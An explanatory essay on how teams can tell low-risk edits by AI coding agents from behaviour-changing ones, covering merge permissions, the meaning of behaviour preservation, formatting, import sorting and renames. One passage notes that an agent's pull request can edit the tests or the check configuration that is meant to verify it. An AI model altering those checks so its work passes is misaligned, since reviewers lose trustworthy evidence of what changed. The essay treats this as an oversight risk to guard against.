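# Low-risk and behaviour-changing edits: sorting and approving code changes made by AI agents

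## How an agent's edit enters a shared repository, and what counts as behaviour

A coding agent is an AI system that reads source code, edits files, runs commands and submits the result as a proposed change. Software teams keep their code in a shared repository, which holds the current files and the history of every change to them. An agent's work reaches other people only when it enters the repository. Some proposed changes alter the code's layout or the names in it, while others alter what the program does.

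Reviewing proposed changes takes skilled people a lot of time, so a team has good reason to separate low-risk edits from behaviour-changing ones. Reviewers would rather spend that time on edits that might break something and let the rest merge on automated checks alone. But an edit that looks like tidying can still break other people's programs, so the team needs to know what it means for an edit to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and for whom.

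### From instruction to merge

Suppose a developer gives an agent this instruction: simplify the tokenizer, and don't change what it does. (A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, or tokens, such as the words of a sentence.) The agent comes across `getTokenList`, a function that gives other code the full list of tokens, and shortens it:

```diff
- final List<String> list = new ArrayList<>(tokens.length);  // make a new, empty list
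- Collections.addAll(list, tokens);                          // copy every token into it
- return list;                                               // give the copy to the caller
+ return Arrays.asList(tokens);                              // present the internal array as a list
```

Developers call such a listing a diff. The line with a plus sign replaces the lines with a minus sign. The instruction is invented, but the edit is real and shipped in a well-known Java library in 2022, before coding agents of this sort were in use. It is a refactoring, a restructuring of code that is claimed to keep its behaviour the same, and a reviewer in a hurry could easily approve it.

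The agent makes the edit in a working copy, a private copy of the repository. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's repositories, provides an agent called Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore and change code in its own temporary environment. There, an agent will usually also run the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a test fails, the agent can edit again before the change reaches anyone else.

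When the tests pass, the agent saves its edits as a commit (a recorded set of changes) on a branch, which is a line of development separate from the main one. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the shared code. Each time someone opens or updates a pull request, a continuous integration service builds the program with the proposed change and runs the team's checks. Many of these checks repeat what the agent has already run, but the team chooses them, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its testing. The protection is incomplete because a pull request can also contain edits to the tests or to the files that configure the checks. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns reviewers to be especially alert to edits to those configuration files.

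Someone then approves the edit. Repository administrators can require a certain number of approvals before a merge, and they can name code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that the site automatically asks code owners for a review when a pull request changes their files, and that administrators can require their approval.

Once the change is approved and merged, every developer who updates their copy receives it, and users get it in the next release. If it causes trouble, someone can revert it by merging a later change that undoes it. A revert restores only the code. Records that the program wrote in the meantime stay as they are, and customers who installed the faulty release keep it until they install another.

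### Permission to edit and permission to merge

Permission for an agent to edit its own working copy is separate from permission to merge the result into shared code. The two are easy to confuse because both let the agent "change the code". Mistakes are much more serious in shared code, because everyone else builds on it. A bad edit in a working copy can be discarded with its branch, though the commands an agent runs while editing can do damage of their own and raise a separate question.

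A developer who tells an agent to stop asking before each edit therefore gives up very little control, as long as someone must still approve the merge. GitHub's default settings follow this pattern. Only people with write access to a repository can assign work to the agent, and the agent can push to only one branch, according to GitHub's list of risks. The person who assigned the task can approve the resulting pull request, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else must also approve it. This makes sense if we think of the requester as a kind of co-author.

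There is also a permission in between, to run the automated checks. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the company's agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project, because the checks don't start until a human presses a button. This approval is required because the checks are programs that may have access to passwords and tokens, which the agent's code could misuse. The wait slows the agent down, since the test results aren't available until someone presses the button. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to switch off this requirement without changing the permission to merge.

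Permission to merge no longer has to come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces an option that lets administrators count an AI reviewer's approval toward the required approvals and choose the file paths where it counts. The option is in public preview and off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's earlier approval. File paths are a crude way to sort edits. They separate the documentation folder from the payment code well enough, but `getTokenList` is in an ordinary source file, where one edit might fix a comment and the next might break every caller.

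### Why the volume of edits makes sorting urgent

The pressure to merge some edits without human review comes mostly from the number of edits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through a steep rise in that number. The anonymous company sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

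He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They used the AI tools' own logs to date each developer's first use, then compared the developer's monthly output before and after that date. To account for changes that affected everyone, they also compared these developers with other developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. This method is called a staggered difference-in-differences design.

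Authored pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. This figure covers the 564 of 802 developers who had at least three active months, and it is a raw before-and-after ratio, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. After removing the changes that all developers shared, He and colleagues put the effect of AI use at 1.46 times, their main estimate. That estimate is still uncertain because developers decided for themselves when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Of two stricter methods for estimating the effect of adoption, one gave a smaller effect of borderline significance and the other gave an effect indistinguishable from zero. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company put no limit on AI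 spending and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

Whatever caused the rise, the load on each reviewer about doubled, because total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times. Meta has also described this kind of strain on reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half. AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

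It is hard to tell whether this did any harm. Reverts did not increase as a share of pull requests, and authors were not unusually likely to open bug fixes after their AI-labelled work had merged. He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Their data don't include incidents or undiscovered defects, and the share of reverts can stay flat because the total number of pull requests has grown so much.

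The extra pull requests were not mainly chores, which limits how much a team could gain by sorting. He and colleagues classified pull requests by title and estimated that each developer's features grew by a factor of 2.1, bug fixes by 2.6, and maintenance (dependency updates, tests, documentation, cleanup) by 1.9, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests together. The share of pull requests that changed ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Letting harmless edits skip the queue would relieve some of the load, but these numbers don't show how much, because a third of the titles fitted no category and a title is poor evidence of whether behaviour changed. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go without human review, and companies need a criterion to do that.

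### What it means to preserve behaviour

The obvious criterion is that the program does the same thing after the edit as before. Making this exact takes two choices. Let P be the program before the edit and P′ the program after it. Choose a set of inputs I, and a set of observers O, where an observer is any person or program outside P that receives something from it. Write o(P, i) for what observer o receives when P runs on input i. Then the edit preserves behaviour, for I and O, when

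o(P, i) = o(P′, i) for every input i in I and every observer o in O.

An edit is behaviour-changing if even one observer would see a difference on even one input. "Input" must include everything the run depends on, including stored files, the clock and the order in which parallel tasks finish. Otherwise, an unchanged program could behave differently on the same input from one run to the next.

A claim that an edit preserves behaviour is incomplete unless it names the inputs and the observers. People who agree about the code can still disagree about these, and most of the difficulty is in deciding on the observers.

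The most familiar observers are callers, meaning other code that uses the edited function. If a function is private to one file, the agent can find and check all its callers. If it belongs to the public interface, the part of a program meant for outside code to use, some callers are in repositories that the agent will never read. An edit can also affect a caller's source code without affecting the compiled program. The release notes of Apache Commons Text, the Java library that contains the tokenizer, list the removal of an unused exception from a method's declaration, with a comment that this preserves binary compatibility but not source compatibility. Programs already compiled against the library would keep working, but a developer who recompiled one might get an error, because the Java compiler rejects code that handles certain exceptions that can no longer occur. Whether the edit preserved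 behaviour depends on whether a developer recompiling the program counts as an observer.

Users see what appears on the screen. People search for the wording of error messages, and code reacts to particular types of error. (A later release of the same library changed which exception one constructor throws, and the maintainers announced the change.) A monitoring script may search the logs for an exact phrase, so correcting a spelling mistake in a log line can stop an alarm from going off. Timing matters to a caller that gives up after two seconds. Stored data matters to the next version of the program, which has to read what this version wrote.

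Researchers also draw the boundary by hand. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) count outputs, exceptions, externally visible state, and timing or synchronization as behaviour. They instructed an AI model to look for these kinds of change, but their instructions are inconsistent about logging. One line treats any added logging as potentially behaviour-changing, while another counts it only if the interface's contract covers it, which reflects how unsettled the question is. They also show that a change in behaviour can be hard to notice. In one example, an automated refactoring tool removed a method from a small Python class of word lists, and the program still ran without an error. However, the list now held plain strings instead of special word objects, which could be detected only by checking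 the type of the elements.

A sensible working definition of behaviour includes what the documentation promises and what known callers rely on, though it leaves out the unknown callers of a public interface. Counting only the observers that the tests represent is too narrow, while counting every conceivable observer would mean that almost no edit preserves behaviour. In many languages, for example, an error report includes the line number where the program failed, so adding one blank line near the top of a file changes the report.

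### Why no tool can settle every case

Even after a team has specified the inputs and the observers, no tool can always tell correctly whether an edited program computes the same thing as the old version. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any question about what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) where the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No general procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program.

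No checker can correctly decide, for every edit, whether the old and new versions of the code are equivalent. Suppose one could. For any program Q and input x, we could give it two versions of a function: the old version returns zero, and the new version runs Q on x, discards the result, and then returns zero. If Q finishes, both versions return the same thing. If Q runs forever, the new version never returns. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any program finishes on a given input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

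(A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to it. The number of possible states is so large that this is no comfort.)

The theorem still allows a proof that a particular edit is safe, and for some kinds of edit that proof is easy. A parser, the part of a compiler that reads source code, turns the text into a syntax tree, which records which expression belongs inside which statement and omits most of the layout. If the code has the same tree before and after an edit, a tool can usually conclude that the program is the same. If the trees differ, as they do for `getTokenList`, the comparison doesn't show whether behaviour changed. Tests can prove that an edit changed behaviour if one input gives different results before and after it, but passing tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

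Nobody can build a checker that always answers and is always right, so designers have to choose which failure they prefer. For automatic approval, the serious failure is a false low, where the checker classes a risky or behaviour-changing edit as low-risk.

### The getTokenList edit, worked through

The tokenizer edit is a good test of the definition. It is an example in *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for detecting commits that change behaviour. Before the edit, the method copied the tokens into a new list, which the caller could change freely. After the edit, it returns a view, an object that looks like a list but stores nothing and passes every request to the tokenizer's internal array. Java arrays have a fixed length, so the view does too.

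The declared type of the result is a list of strings both before and after the edit, so the compiler still accepts every caller. The effect of the edit depends on what the caller does. Say the text is "pear apple fig".

A caller that only reads the list gets pear, apple, fig, as before. If these were the only observers, the edit would preserve behaviour and save a little time and memory.

A caller that adds a fourth word now fails with an `UnsupportedOperationException`. Java throws it at the line that adds the word, which may be far from the tokenizer and in a different company's code.

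A caller that sorts the list gets apple, fig, pear, with no error. But the sort reorders the tokenizer's own array, so the next piece of code that reads the tokenizer's first token gets apple instead of pear. Ayub and colleagues call this aliasing, where two parts of a program share storage without the programmer intending it. This is probably the worse of the two failures, because the program keeps running and the wrong answer appears somewhere else.

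Callers that modify the list count as observers here because the documentation allows them to modify it. According to the reference pages that SciJava hosts, the method returns a copy of the tokens as an "independent modifiable list", and after the edit the list was neither independent nor modifiable. The edit shipped in version 1.10.0 of the library, in September 2022. The release notes list several tidy-ups, such as the removal of a redundant local variable, but don't mention `getTokenList`. A user who had upgraded from 1.9 then reported to Apache that adding and removing elements now threw exceptions, contrary to the documentation. The maintainers restored the independent list in version 1.11.0, in October 2023. Presumably no test in the project had tried to add an element to the list, or the edit would have failed the checks.

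### Intended changes, unintended changes and defects

Calling the `getTokenList` edit a bug conflates whether the author meant to change the behaviour with whether the resulting behaviour is wrong.

Programmers routinely change a program's behaviour on purpose. The release that broke `getTokenList` also turned off certain network and script lookups by default. This would affect any program that relied on those lookups, and the maintainers described the change in the release notes, with instructions for restoring the old behaviour. A reviewer of such a pull request can consider whether the change is a good idea.

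An unintended change is one that the author didn't know about. The pull request description leaves it out, so reviewers can't consider it. The `getTokenList` edit looks like a clear case. An unintended change may still be harmless, such as when a refactoring happens to make a function faster without causing problems for any caller.

A defect is a mismatch between what a program does and what it should do according to its documentation, its specification or its users' reasonable expectations. It need not come from a recent edit. In the same release, the maintainers corrected a measure of string distance that had been returning similarity values. Every behaviour-preserving edit made before that correction would have kept the defect. The correction was an intended change of behaviour, but an intended change can also introduce a defect if the author's plan is mistaken, even when they carry it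 out exactly.

So a checker can correctly detect whether an edit changes behaviour without showing whether the code is right. If an agent is told to simplify the tokenizer without changing what it does, any change that a relevant observer can see violates the instruction, even if somebody would have welcomed that change in a separate pull request.

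## Formatting edits: why most are harmless and which are not

In most languages, the parser uses spaces and line breaks only to tell where one word ends and the next begins, so two files that differ only in layout produce the same syntax tree. Formatting edits are therefore the easiest kind for a tool to check, although there are more exceptions than most programmers would guess.

### Comparing syntax trees

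Suppose an agent wants to spread a line of Python over several lines. The old version is

```python
total = price*(1+tax)
```

and the new version is

```python
total = price * (
    1 + tax
)
```

The checker parses the old file into a tree, which looks roughly like this:

```text
assign to total
  multiply
    price
    add
      1
      tax
```

It then parses the new file and goes through both trees in the same order, comparing the type and contents of each entry. Here they all match, so the checker accepts the edit. The tree doesn't include the parentheses, but it preserves their effect by placing the addition below the multiplication. If the agent had dropped the parentheses and written `price * 1 + tax`, the addition would be at the top, and a price of 100 with a tax of 0.2 would come to 100.2 instead of 120. The checker rejects the edit if it finds any difference, or if either version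 fails to parse. A rejected edit may still be harmless, but someone has to confirm that another way.

Black, a widely used Python formatter, runs this comparison on its own output. Besides changing whitespace, it swaps single quotes for double quotes, adds trailing commas and removes redundant parentheses. A single comma can change the program, because `(5)` is a number in Python and `(5,)` is a tuple (a type of sequence) with one element. If the check finds a problem, Black raises an error and leaves the file untouched, according to Black's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The check slows Black down, and users can skip it with the `--fast` option.

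*The Black code style*, SysPlant's copy of Black's style guide, lists three differences that Black tolerates between the trees. Black trims and re-indents docstrings, the strings that document a function or class, because the maintainers know of no real use of docstrings that depends on this whitespace. It adds or removes parentheses in `del` statements, which changes the tree but not what the interpreter does. It may also move comments, including type comments, an older way to declare types that Python's parser can record in the tree.

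In practice the comparison can be looser than these exceptions suggest. An earlier version of Black's *parsing.py* strips the spaces from both ends of every line in every string, not only in docstrings, before it compares the trees. If someone changed `"Total: "` to `"Total:"`, the check would pass, though users would no longer see a space between the colon and the price. Black isn't designed to make such an edit, so this hardly matters for Black itself, but it matters a lot to a team that uses the check to verify an agent's edits.

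Formatters also have bugs. Black's *fuzz.py* tests for them by formatting randomly generated Python and checking that the result is equivalent to the original. Black's *Change Log* for 2026 still lists fixes for an experimental feature that changed the value of some strings, and for a case where Black turned a tuple into a function call. It is unclear from the entries whether the equivalence check had stopped these errors from reaching anyone's files.

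The comparison would probably have missed two other bugs on the same list. Black corrupted some files that didn't use UTF-8, the usual text encoding, and it could move a comment declaring a file's encoding into the first two lines, where Python acts on it. The comparison starts from text that Black has already decoded, so it can't detect encoding mistakes. An older Python version also can't check newer syntax, because it can't parse it. Black has warned users about this since version 26.3.0.

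### Where layout carries meaning

In Python, layout can change what the code does, because indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or a condition.

```diff
 for order in orders:
     ship(order)
-    send_receipt(order)
+send_receipt(order)
```

Before this edit, the program sends a receipt for every order. Afterwards, it still ships every order but sends a receipt only for the last one. If there are no orders, it crashes because `order` has no value. The edit removes four spaces, so reviewers who hide whitespace changes won't see it. The tree comparison detects it because the call is no longer inside the loop.

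JavaScript programmers can leave out the semicolon at the end of many statements because the parser inserts one at certain line breaks. *Semicolon insertion*, a help page for GitHub's code-analysis tool CodeQL, advises against relying on this because it can mask subtle errors.

```js
return { total: 5 };   // returns an object

return                 // returns nothing
{ total: 5 };
```

A line break after `return` ends the statement, so the function returns `undefined`. The parser reports no error because it reads the next line as a block of code with a label called `total`. If the braces held two properties, the same edit would cause a syntax error, which is much easier to notice. Here too, the two versions have different syntax trees.

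A checker for Python or JavaScript can't check the other files in a repository. Make, a tool that builds programs, normally requires each command in its Makefile to start with a tab. If an agent replaces the tabs with spaces, the file may look identical, but the build stops with an error. YAML, a common format for configuration files, uses indentation for nesting. Shifting a `timeout` setting two spaces to the left can move it from the database settings to the server settings, and the file still loads. For YAML, a checker should load both versions and compare the resulting data.

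Approval rules can easily let through edits that change what a program does. WordPress VIP, which hosts websites, has a bot that automatically approves PHP changes if they affect only whitespace, comments and other non-functional parts. According to WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021), the bot also approves changes to `.yml`, `.json` and `.ini` files based on their extension, because they contain no PHP or JavaScript. But these files can contain settings that determine how a program behaves.

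Whitespace inside quotation marks is data, so if an agent re-indents a multi-line email template, the recipients get different spacing. A strict tree comparison catches this because the tree holds the exact contents of each string. Changes to docstrings can matter too, because some projects run the code examples inside them as tests, and Ruff, another Python formatter, can reformat those examples.

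The checker can accept harmful edits to comments. Most parsers drop comments, so the syntax trees match however the comments change, but other tools read some of them. In Python, `# noqa` silences a linter (a program that looks for suspicious code) on one line, and `# type: ignore` does the same for a type checker. In Go, a comment such as `//go:build linux` near the top of a file restricts the file to one operating system. If an agent moves that comment below the line that names the package, Go ignores it and compiles the file for other systems too.

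Black tries to keep special comments in place, but its maintainers acknowledge that it can't always recognize them. The version of the comparison code described above checks that the number of `# type: ignore` comments matches, but doesn't check their positions. If one moves to another line, the program runs as before, but the type checker may report an error the team had chosen to silence, or hide one nobody has seen. A check meant for agents should therefore compare the comments and their positions separately.

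A program's behaviour can even depend on its own layout. In *The Blurry Line Between Formatting and Style*, Goldberg gives an example of JavaScript code that reads the text of one of its functions and prints a different message depending on whether it finds tabs or spaces. Goldberg has never seen this cause a problem in practice, and a team can reasonably leave such effects out of its definition of behaviour.

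### Why sorting imports is not formatting

An import is a line that loads another file, or module, so that the code can use what is in it. In Python and JavaScript, loading a module for the first time also runs the code at its top level. Sorting imports alphabetically, which many developers think of as tidying, can therefore change the order in which the modules' code runs.

For example, a script may add a folder to the list of places where Python looks for modules, then import a module from that folder. According to the documentation of µsort, an import sorter that Meta uses in production, the older tool isort tries to move the import to the top of the file, above the line that adds the folder, and Python may then be unable to find the module.

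Order also matters when two modules import each other:

```python
# shop.py
from rates import vat    # needs vat immediately

# rates.py
import shop              # needs only the module, for later use
vat = 0.2
```

Sorting imports can break a program when two modules import each other. Suppose `shop` needs the value `vat` from `rates` while loading, and `rates` imports `shop` before setting `vat`. If the main program imports `shop` first, Python starts loading `shop` and then loads `rates`, which imports the half-loaded `shop` without error and sets `vat`. `shop` then gets the value it needs. If sorting puts `rates` first, Python starts loading `rates` and then `shop`, which tries to import `vat` before `rates` has set it, so the program stops with an error. CodeQL's *Module-level cyclic import* classifies such cycles as errors because parts of a half-loaded module may not exist yet.

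A user of isort reported a failure of this kind in a simulation program. However, the example files in the report would fail with the imports in either order, because each module imports a name from the other while both are still loading. Reordering imports can cause such failures, but the report is poor evidence that isort caused this one.

µsort reduces the risk by sorting only within blocks of imports and never moving an import across other code. This rule protects the script that changes the search path, but by itself it wouldn't protect the main program in the `shop` example, where the two imports are next to each other.

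Tools differ on whether import sorting belongs in a formatter. Prettier's *Rationale* says that the output of Prettier, a formatter for JavaScript and other languages, must behave exactly as the code did before. An older preview of the same page rules out import sorting as unsafe because of side effects. Ruff treats sorting as a lint rule, separate from its formatter, and Ruff's *unsorted-imports (I001)* explains that the rule also removes duplicates. But clang-format, a formatter for C and C++, can sort `#include` lines, whose order can matter because one included file may define something that changes the meaning of the next. A user reported to LLVM, the project behind clang-format, that the tool sorted these lines even with formatting switched off, and the developers later fixed it.

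A change described as "I only ran the formatter" can still alter the order of execution if the formatter sorts imports. A strict syntax tree comparison rejects reordered imports, which is the right default. To approve them automatically, a team needs other evidence, such as a test that starts the program and loads its modules in the new order.

### A formatter's output and a retyped file

An agent can tidy a file by running a formatter or by rewriting the whole file in a new layout. The diffs may look much the same, but the risks differ. A formatter applies fixed rules and, barring bugs, can make only the edits those rules allow. An agent that rewrites the file generates every character again, so it can change a timeout from 30 to 300 or drop a condition that looked redundant, even without intending to.

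The team should therefore check a pull request titled "Formatting only" before relying on that label. The check should be stricter than the one Black runs on its own output. Black's check can allow some changes to docstrings and comments because its maintainers know which changes its rules make. Nobody knows this about a file that an agent has retyped, so the checker should compare every string exactly. It's usually simpler to tell the agent to run the formatter, and the team can then verify the result by running the formatter again.

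### The costs of a large reformatting

Large formatting edits can create a lot of work for a team even when they don't change behaviour. Git, the program that keeps the history of most repositories, combines people's work by comparing lines of text. If one developer reformats a file while another changes its logic, they may both change the same lines. Someone then has to resolve the conflict by hand, and a mistake there can change behaviour. Teams usually try to reformat when few branches are open, and they can run the same formatter on the remaining branches before merging them.

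Upgrading a formatter can also reformat a lot of code. Black keeps its stable style fixed within a calendar year, but the first release of a new year may change it. An agent that runs a different version from everyone else could reformat code nobody asked it to change.

Formatting edits can also hide a logic change from reviewers. If `attempts > 3` becomes `attempts >= 3` in a 600-line diff and the rest is layout, a tired reviewer could easily miss the one edit that matters. Hiding whitespace changes removes some of the layout edits, but it handles statements split over several lines poorly, and it can conceal a real change in Python, where indentation affects behaviour. It's better to put the formatting and the logic in separate commits. The team can then check the formatting commit by comparing syntax trees, and the reviewer sees the logic change as a one-line diff.

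Separate commits also help preserve the line history. Developers use `git blame` to find out who last changed a line and in which commit, often to understand why the code is as it is. After a reformatting, the command shows the formatting commit for every line that changed. Git 2.23 and later can skip chosen commits and attribute each line to the previous commit that changed it. For existing projects switching to Black, the formatter's guide recommends reformatting everything in one commit if possible and recording the commit's identifier in a file called `.git-blame-ignore-revs`, which GitHub and GitLab use automatically.

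Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines all its commits into one and puts the formatting and logic changes back together. The project guide *Ignore formatting commits with git blame* tells contributors to merge a formatting pull request without squashing it, then open another one to add the commit identifiers to the ignore list.

An ignore list can also hide a mistake. If a listed commit changes logic, `git blame` skips it and attributes the line to whoever edited it before, so a developer tracing a bug starts with the wrong commit. A team should compare the trees before adding any commit to the list.

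## Renames: when a new name leaves the program unchanged

A syntax tree contains the program's names, so a strict comparison of trees rejects every rename, including the harmless ones. To check a rename, a tool has to determine whether each name still refers to the same thing.

A declaration introduces a variable, function, class or field, and a reference uses it. Every language has rules that match references to declarations. A rename preserves behaviour under these conditions:

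1. Every reference to the renamed thing changes to the new name.
2. Nothing else changes. Other things with the same name keep it, and so does unrelated text that happens to contain it.
3. The new name doesn't collide with an existing one. It must not duplicate another declaration in the same place, hide one from further out, or override a method that the class inherits.

Let b(r) be the declaration that reference r resolves to before the rename, and b′(r) the one it resolves to afterwards. If we count the renamed declaration as the same declaration, the rename is safe when b(r) = b′(r) for every reference r and nothing uses the name itself as data. A tool with all the code can often compute b and b′, but finding out what uses the name as data is much harder.

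### A collision that raises no error

Suppose an agent decides that `extra` is a vague name for a parameter and changes it to `fee`:

```diff
 fee = 5                             # fixed booking fee

-def total(price, extra):
-    return price + extra + fee
+def total(price, fee):
+    return price + fee + fee
```

`total(100, 2)` returns 107 before the edit and 104 after it, with no error. Python looks for a name inside the function first, so both uses of `fee` now refer to the parameter, and the function no longer adds the booking fee. The agent updated every reference to `extra` and changed nothing else, so a checker that looks only for consistent replacement would pass the edit. A test with an extra charge of 5 would also pass, because both versions return 110.

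A similar accident can happen across two codebases through inheritance. *The Role of Refactorings in API Evolution* (Dig and Johnson, 2005) describes how a framework's developers can add a method with the same name and parameters as a method in somebody's application. If the application's class inherits from the framework's class, the framework starts calling the application's method instead of its own. Renaming a framework method can have the same effect.

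Reusing a name doesn't always cause a collision. Ayub and colleagues show a commit to a Java library that renamed a private method from `defensiveCopy` to `clone`, although every Java object already inherits a method called `clone`. Java distinguishes methods by their parameters as well as their names. The renamed method takes an array and the inherited one takes no arguments, so calls still reach the right method.

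### References that a tool cannot find

All the references to a local variable are normally inside one function, so a tool can read the whole function and check all three conditions. This gets harder once a name leaves the code as text. In Python, a program can build a name while it runs:

```python
export = getattr(exporter, "export_" + file_type)
```

Code can look up a method by a name it builds while the program runs, which programmers call reflection. For example, a line that joins `export_` to the value of `file_type` finds the method `export_csv` when that value is `"csv"`. An agent that renames the method to `write_csv` may find no other mention of `export_csv` in the repository. The line still looks for the old name, so the program fails when a user asks for a CSV file.

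Many libraries use names in this way automatically. A library that turns objects into JSON, a text format for exchanging data, often uses the field names as keys. If an agent renames the field `surname` in a server's code, a phone app that reads `surname` from the server's JSON will no longer find it. Database libraries often derive column names from field names too.

Some of these failures raise no error. An environment variable is a setting that a program receives from the system that starts it, and the people who run the program may set it outside the repository. If the renamed code reads `BILLING_URL` while the server still provides `PAYMENT_URL`, the program may fall back on a default address. Some web template engines print nothing when a field named in the template, such as `{{ order.total }}`, is missing, so a customer could receive an invoice with no total.

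A text search of the repository would find the template and perhaps a deployment file that sets the variable, but not names the program assembles at run time or anything in another repository.

### The Rope study and its model judge

Python itself also uses certain names. When a program creates an object, Python calls the class's `__new__` method, although the code that creates the object doesn't mention `__new__`. Oliveira and colleagues found that Rope, an open-source refactoring tool for Python, would rename this method anyway:

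```diff
 class Word(unicode):
-    def __new__(cls, string, pos_tag=None):
+    def get_instance(cls, string, pos_tag=None):
```

A `Word` is a piece of text that can carry a grammatical tag. After the rename, Python uses the `__new__` that `Word` inherits from the ordinary text type. That method doesn't accept `pos_tag`, so code that creates a word with a tag fails. Rope didn't update such code because it contains `Word(...)`, not the name `__new__`.

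The researchers examined 217 pairs of programs, before and after a refactoring by Rope. All the refactorings were of TextBlob, a language-processing library, and all had apparently succeeded. An experienced Python developer labelled 64 of them as behaviour-changing, and the researchers grouped these by cause into 13 distinct bugs. Rope's developers accepted 12 of the 13 bug reports, under a lenient definition that included any report that kept its bug label and that no maintainer rejected.

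Four of the 13 bugs involve renames. In three of them, Rope allowed a rename involving names that Python treats specially, such as giving one of those names to an ordinary method. In the fourth, renaming a field also changed an import, which then referred to a name that didn't exist. The study can't show how common such failures are, because only 4 of the 64 behaviour-changing edits were renames and 52 came from one other refactoring. The researchers also tried to reproduce the bugs by hand in PyCharm, PyDev and Visual Studio Code, where the editor supported the refactoring, and saw no similar problems.

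They also tested whether an AI model could detect the behaviour-changing edits. They gave each diff to gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, three times and took its most frequent answer. The model's answer matched the developer's label on 84% of the edits. It flagged 91% of the edits the developer had labelled behaviour-changing, and 67% of the edits it flagged had that label.

These figures are weak evidence about renames. A reviewer of a rename needs to find out whether every reference has changed, but the model received only the diff and an instruction to assume that call sites outside it had also been updated, unless the diff showed otherwise. The developer worked from the same diff and criteria. A reference that the agent forgot is on a line that the agent didn't change, so it is often missing from the diff.

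The model can also give a wrong explanation for a correct answer. It correctly flagged Rope's rename of `__new__` to `tags`, but its explanation was that Python would now use the `__new__` method of `object`, Python's most basic type. Python would use the text type's `__new__`, because `Word` inherits from that type.

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a more capable OpenAI model, was much stricter with the same instructions, flagging 197 of the 217 edits, including all 64 that the developer had labelled behaviour-changing. Its reason for flagging the other 133 was often that code outside the diff might use something that had changed. The developer's labels can't show whether it was right about these, because the developer hadn't looked outside the diff either. The developer agreed with the model on all 20 edits it passed, but a judge that passes fewer than one edit in ten wouldn't save reviewers much time.

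### Arranging renames by reach

How much a team must check depends on the name's reach, meaning how far from its declaration it can be used. Each row of this table adds to the checks in the rows above it.

| What has the name | Who may use it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Local variable | The same function | The three conditions, within the function |
| Private member | The same class or file, and libraries that look up members by name | JSON conversion, templates and reflection |
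| Internal module | Anything in the repository | The full build, the tests, and a text search for the old name |
| Public interface | Other repositories | Whether the old name will keep working, and for how long |
| Stored data | Other versions of the program, and records already saved | Whether old and new versions can share the data |

An access keyword such as `private` doesn't always show how widely a name is used. Some Java libraries use the names of private fields when they write JSON, so other programs that read the JSON can depend on those names. In Python, a caller can pass an argument by name, as in `total(100, extra=2)`, so a parameter's name can be used anywhere its function is called.

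Tests are hard to use as evidence for a rename because a test that uses the old name stops working, and in Java it no longer compiles. Ayub and colleagues avoid this by testing unchanged code that calls the renamed method. For example, they test the private `defensiveCopy` method through the public `getConfigurations` method, whose name is the same in both versions. An agent will more often update the tests in the same pull request and report that they all pass. If the agent had to edit a test of a public method to make it compile, outside callers will need the same edit.

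#### Public interfaces

When a framework's developers rename a public method and update all their own callers, the framework behaves as before, but applications that call the old name break. To see how many such breaks come from refactoring, Dig and Johnson compared two major releases of each of four systems: the programming platform Eclipse, the web framework Struts, the logging library log4j and a bank's mortgage framework. They found 236 changes that could break applications. Refactorings made up 84% of them in Eclipse, 81% in the mortgage framework, 90% in Struts and 97% in log4j.

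This finding is about breaking changes, so it doesn't mean that 80% of refactorings break applications. The reported counts add up to 38 renames of methods, fields or classes (16% of the changes) and 59 moves of methods or fields from one class to another.

The percentages also depend on a broad definition of refactoring that includes deleting methods and classes. Without deletions, the share in Struts falls from 90% to 66%. Dig and Johnson include deleted methods because developers typically delete a method after renaming or moving it and supporting the old version for a while.

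For the three open-source systems, Dig and Johnson worked mainly from the developers' own change logs. These probably list renamed methods more reliably than accidental changes in behaviour (the `getTokenList` edit wasn't in its release notes). They present their result as a trend that needs more case studies, but it is still good evidence that an edit a library's developers consider a refactoring can break its users' code.

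Developers can reduce the breakage from a rename by keeping both names for a while. When log4j's developers renamed the class `Category` to `Logger`, they made `Logger` inherit from `Category` and marked the affected methods as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using them. They planned to delete `Category` later.

#### Stored data during a release

Renames of stored data can fail even when one team controls all the code. Suppose an agent renames a database column from `surname` to `family_name` and updates every query in the repository. The tests pass, but many services release a new version by replacing servers a few at a time, so old and new versions use the same database for a while. Queries from the old servers fail if the team renames the column before the release, and queries from the new servers fail during the release if the team waits until it is over.

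The team can avoid both failures by spreading the rename over several releases:

1. Add an empty column called `family_name`.
2. Release a version that writes to both columns and reads from `surname`.
3. Once no older version is running, copy the existing values into `family_name`.
4. Release a version that reads from `family_name` and still writes to both.
5. Once that release is complete, release a version that uses only `family_name`.
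6. Once no server uses `surname`, delete it.

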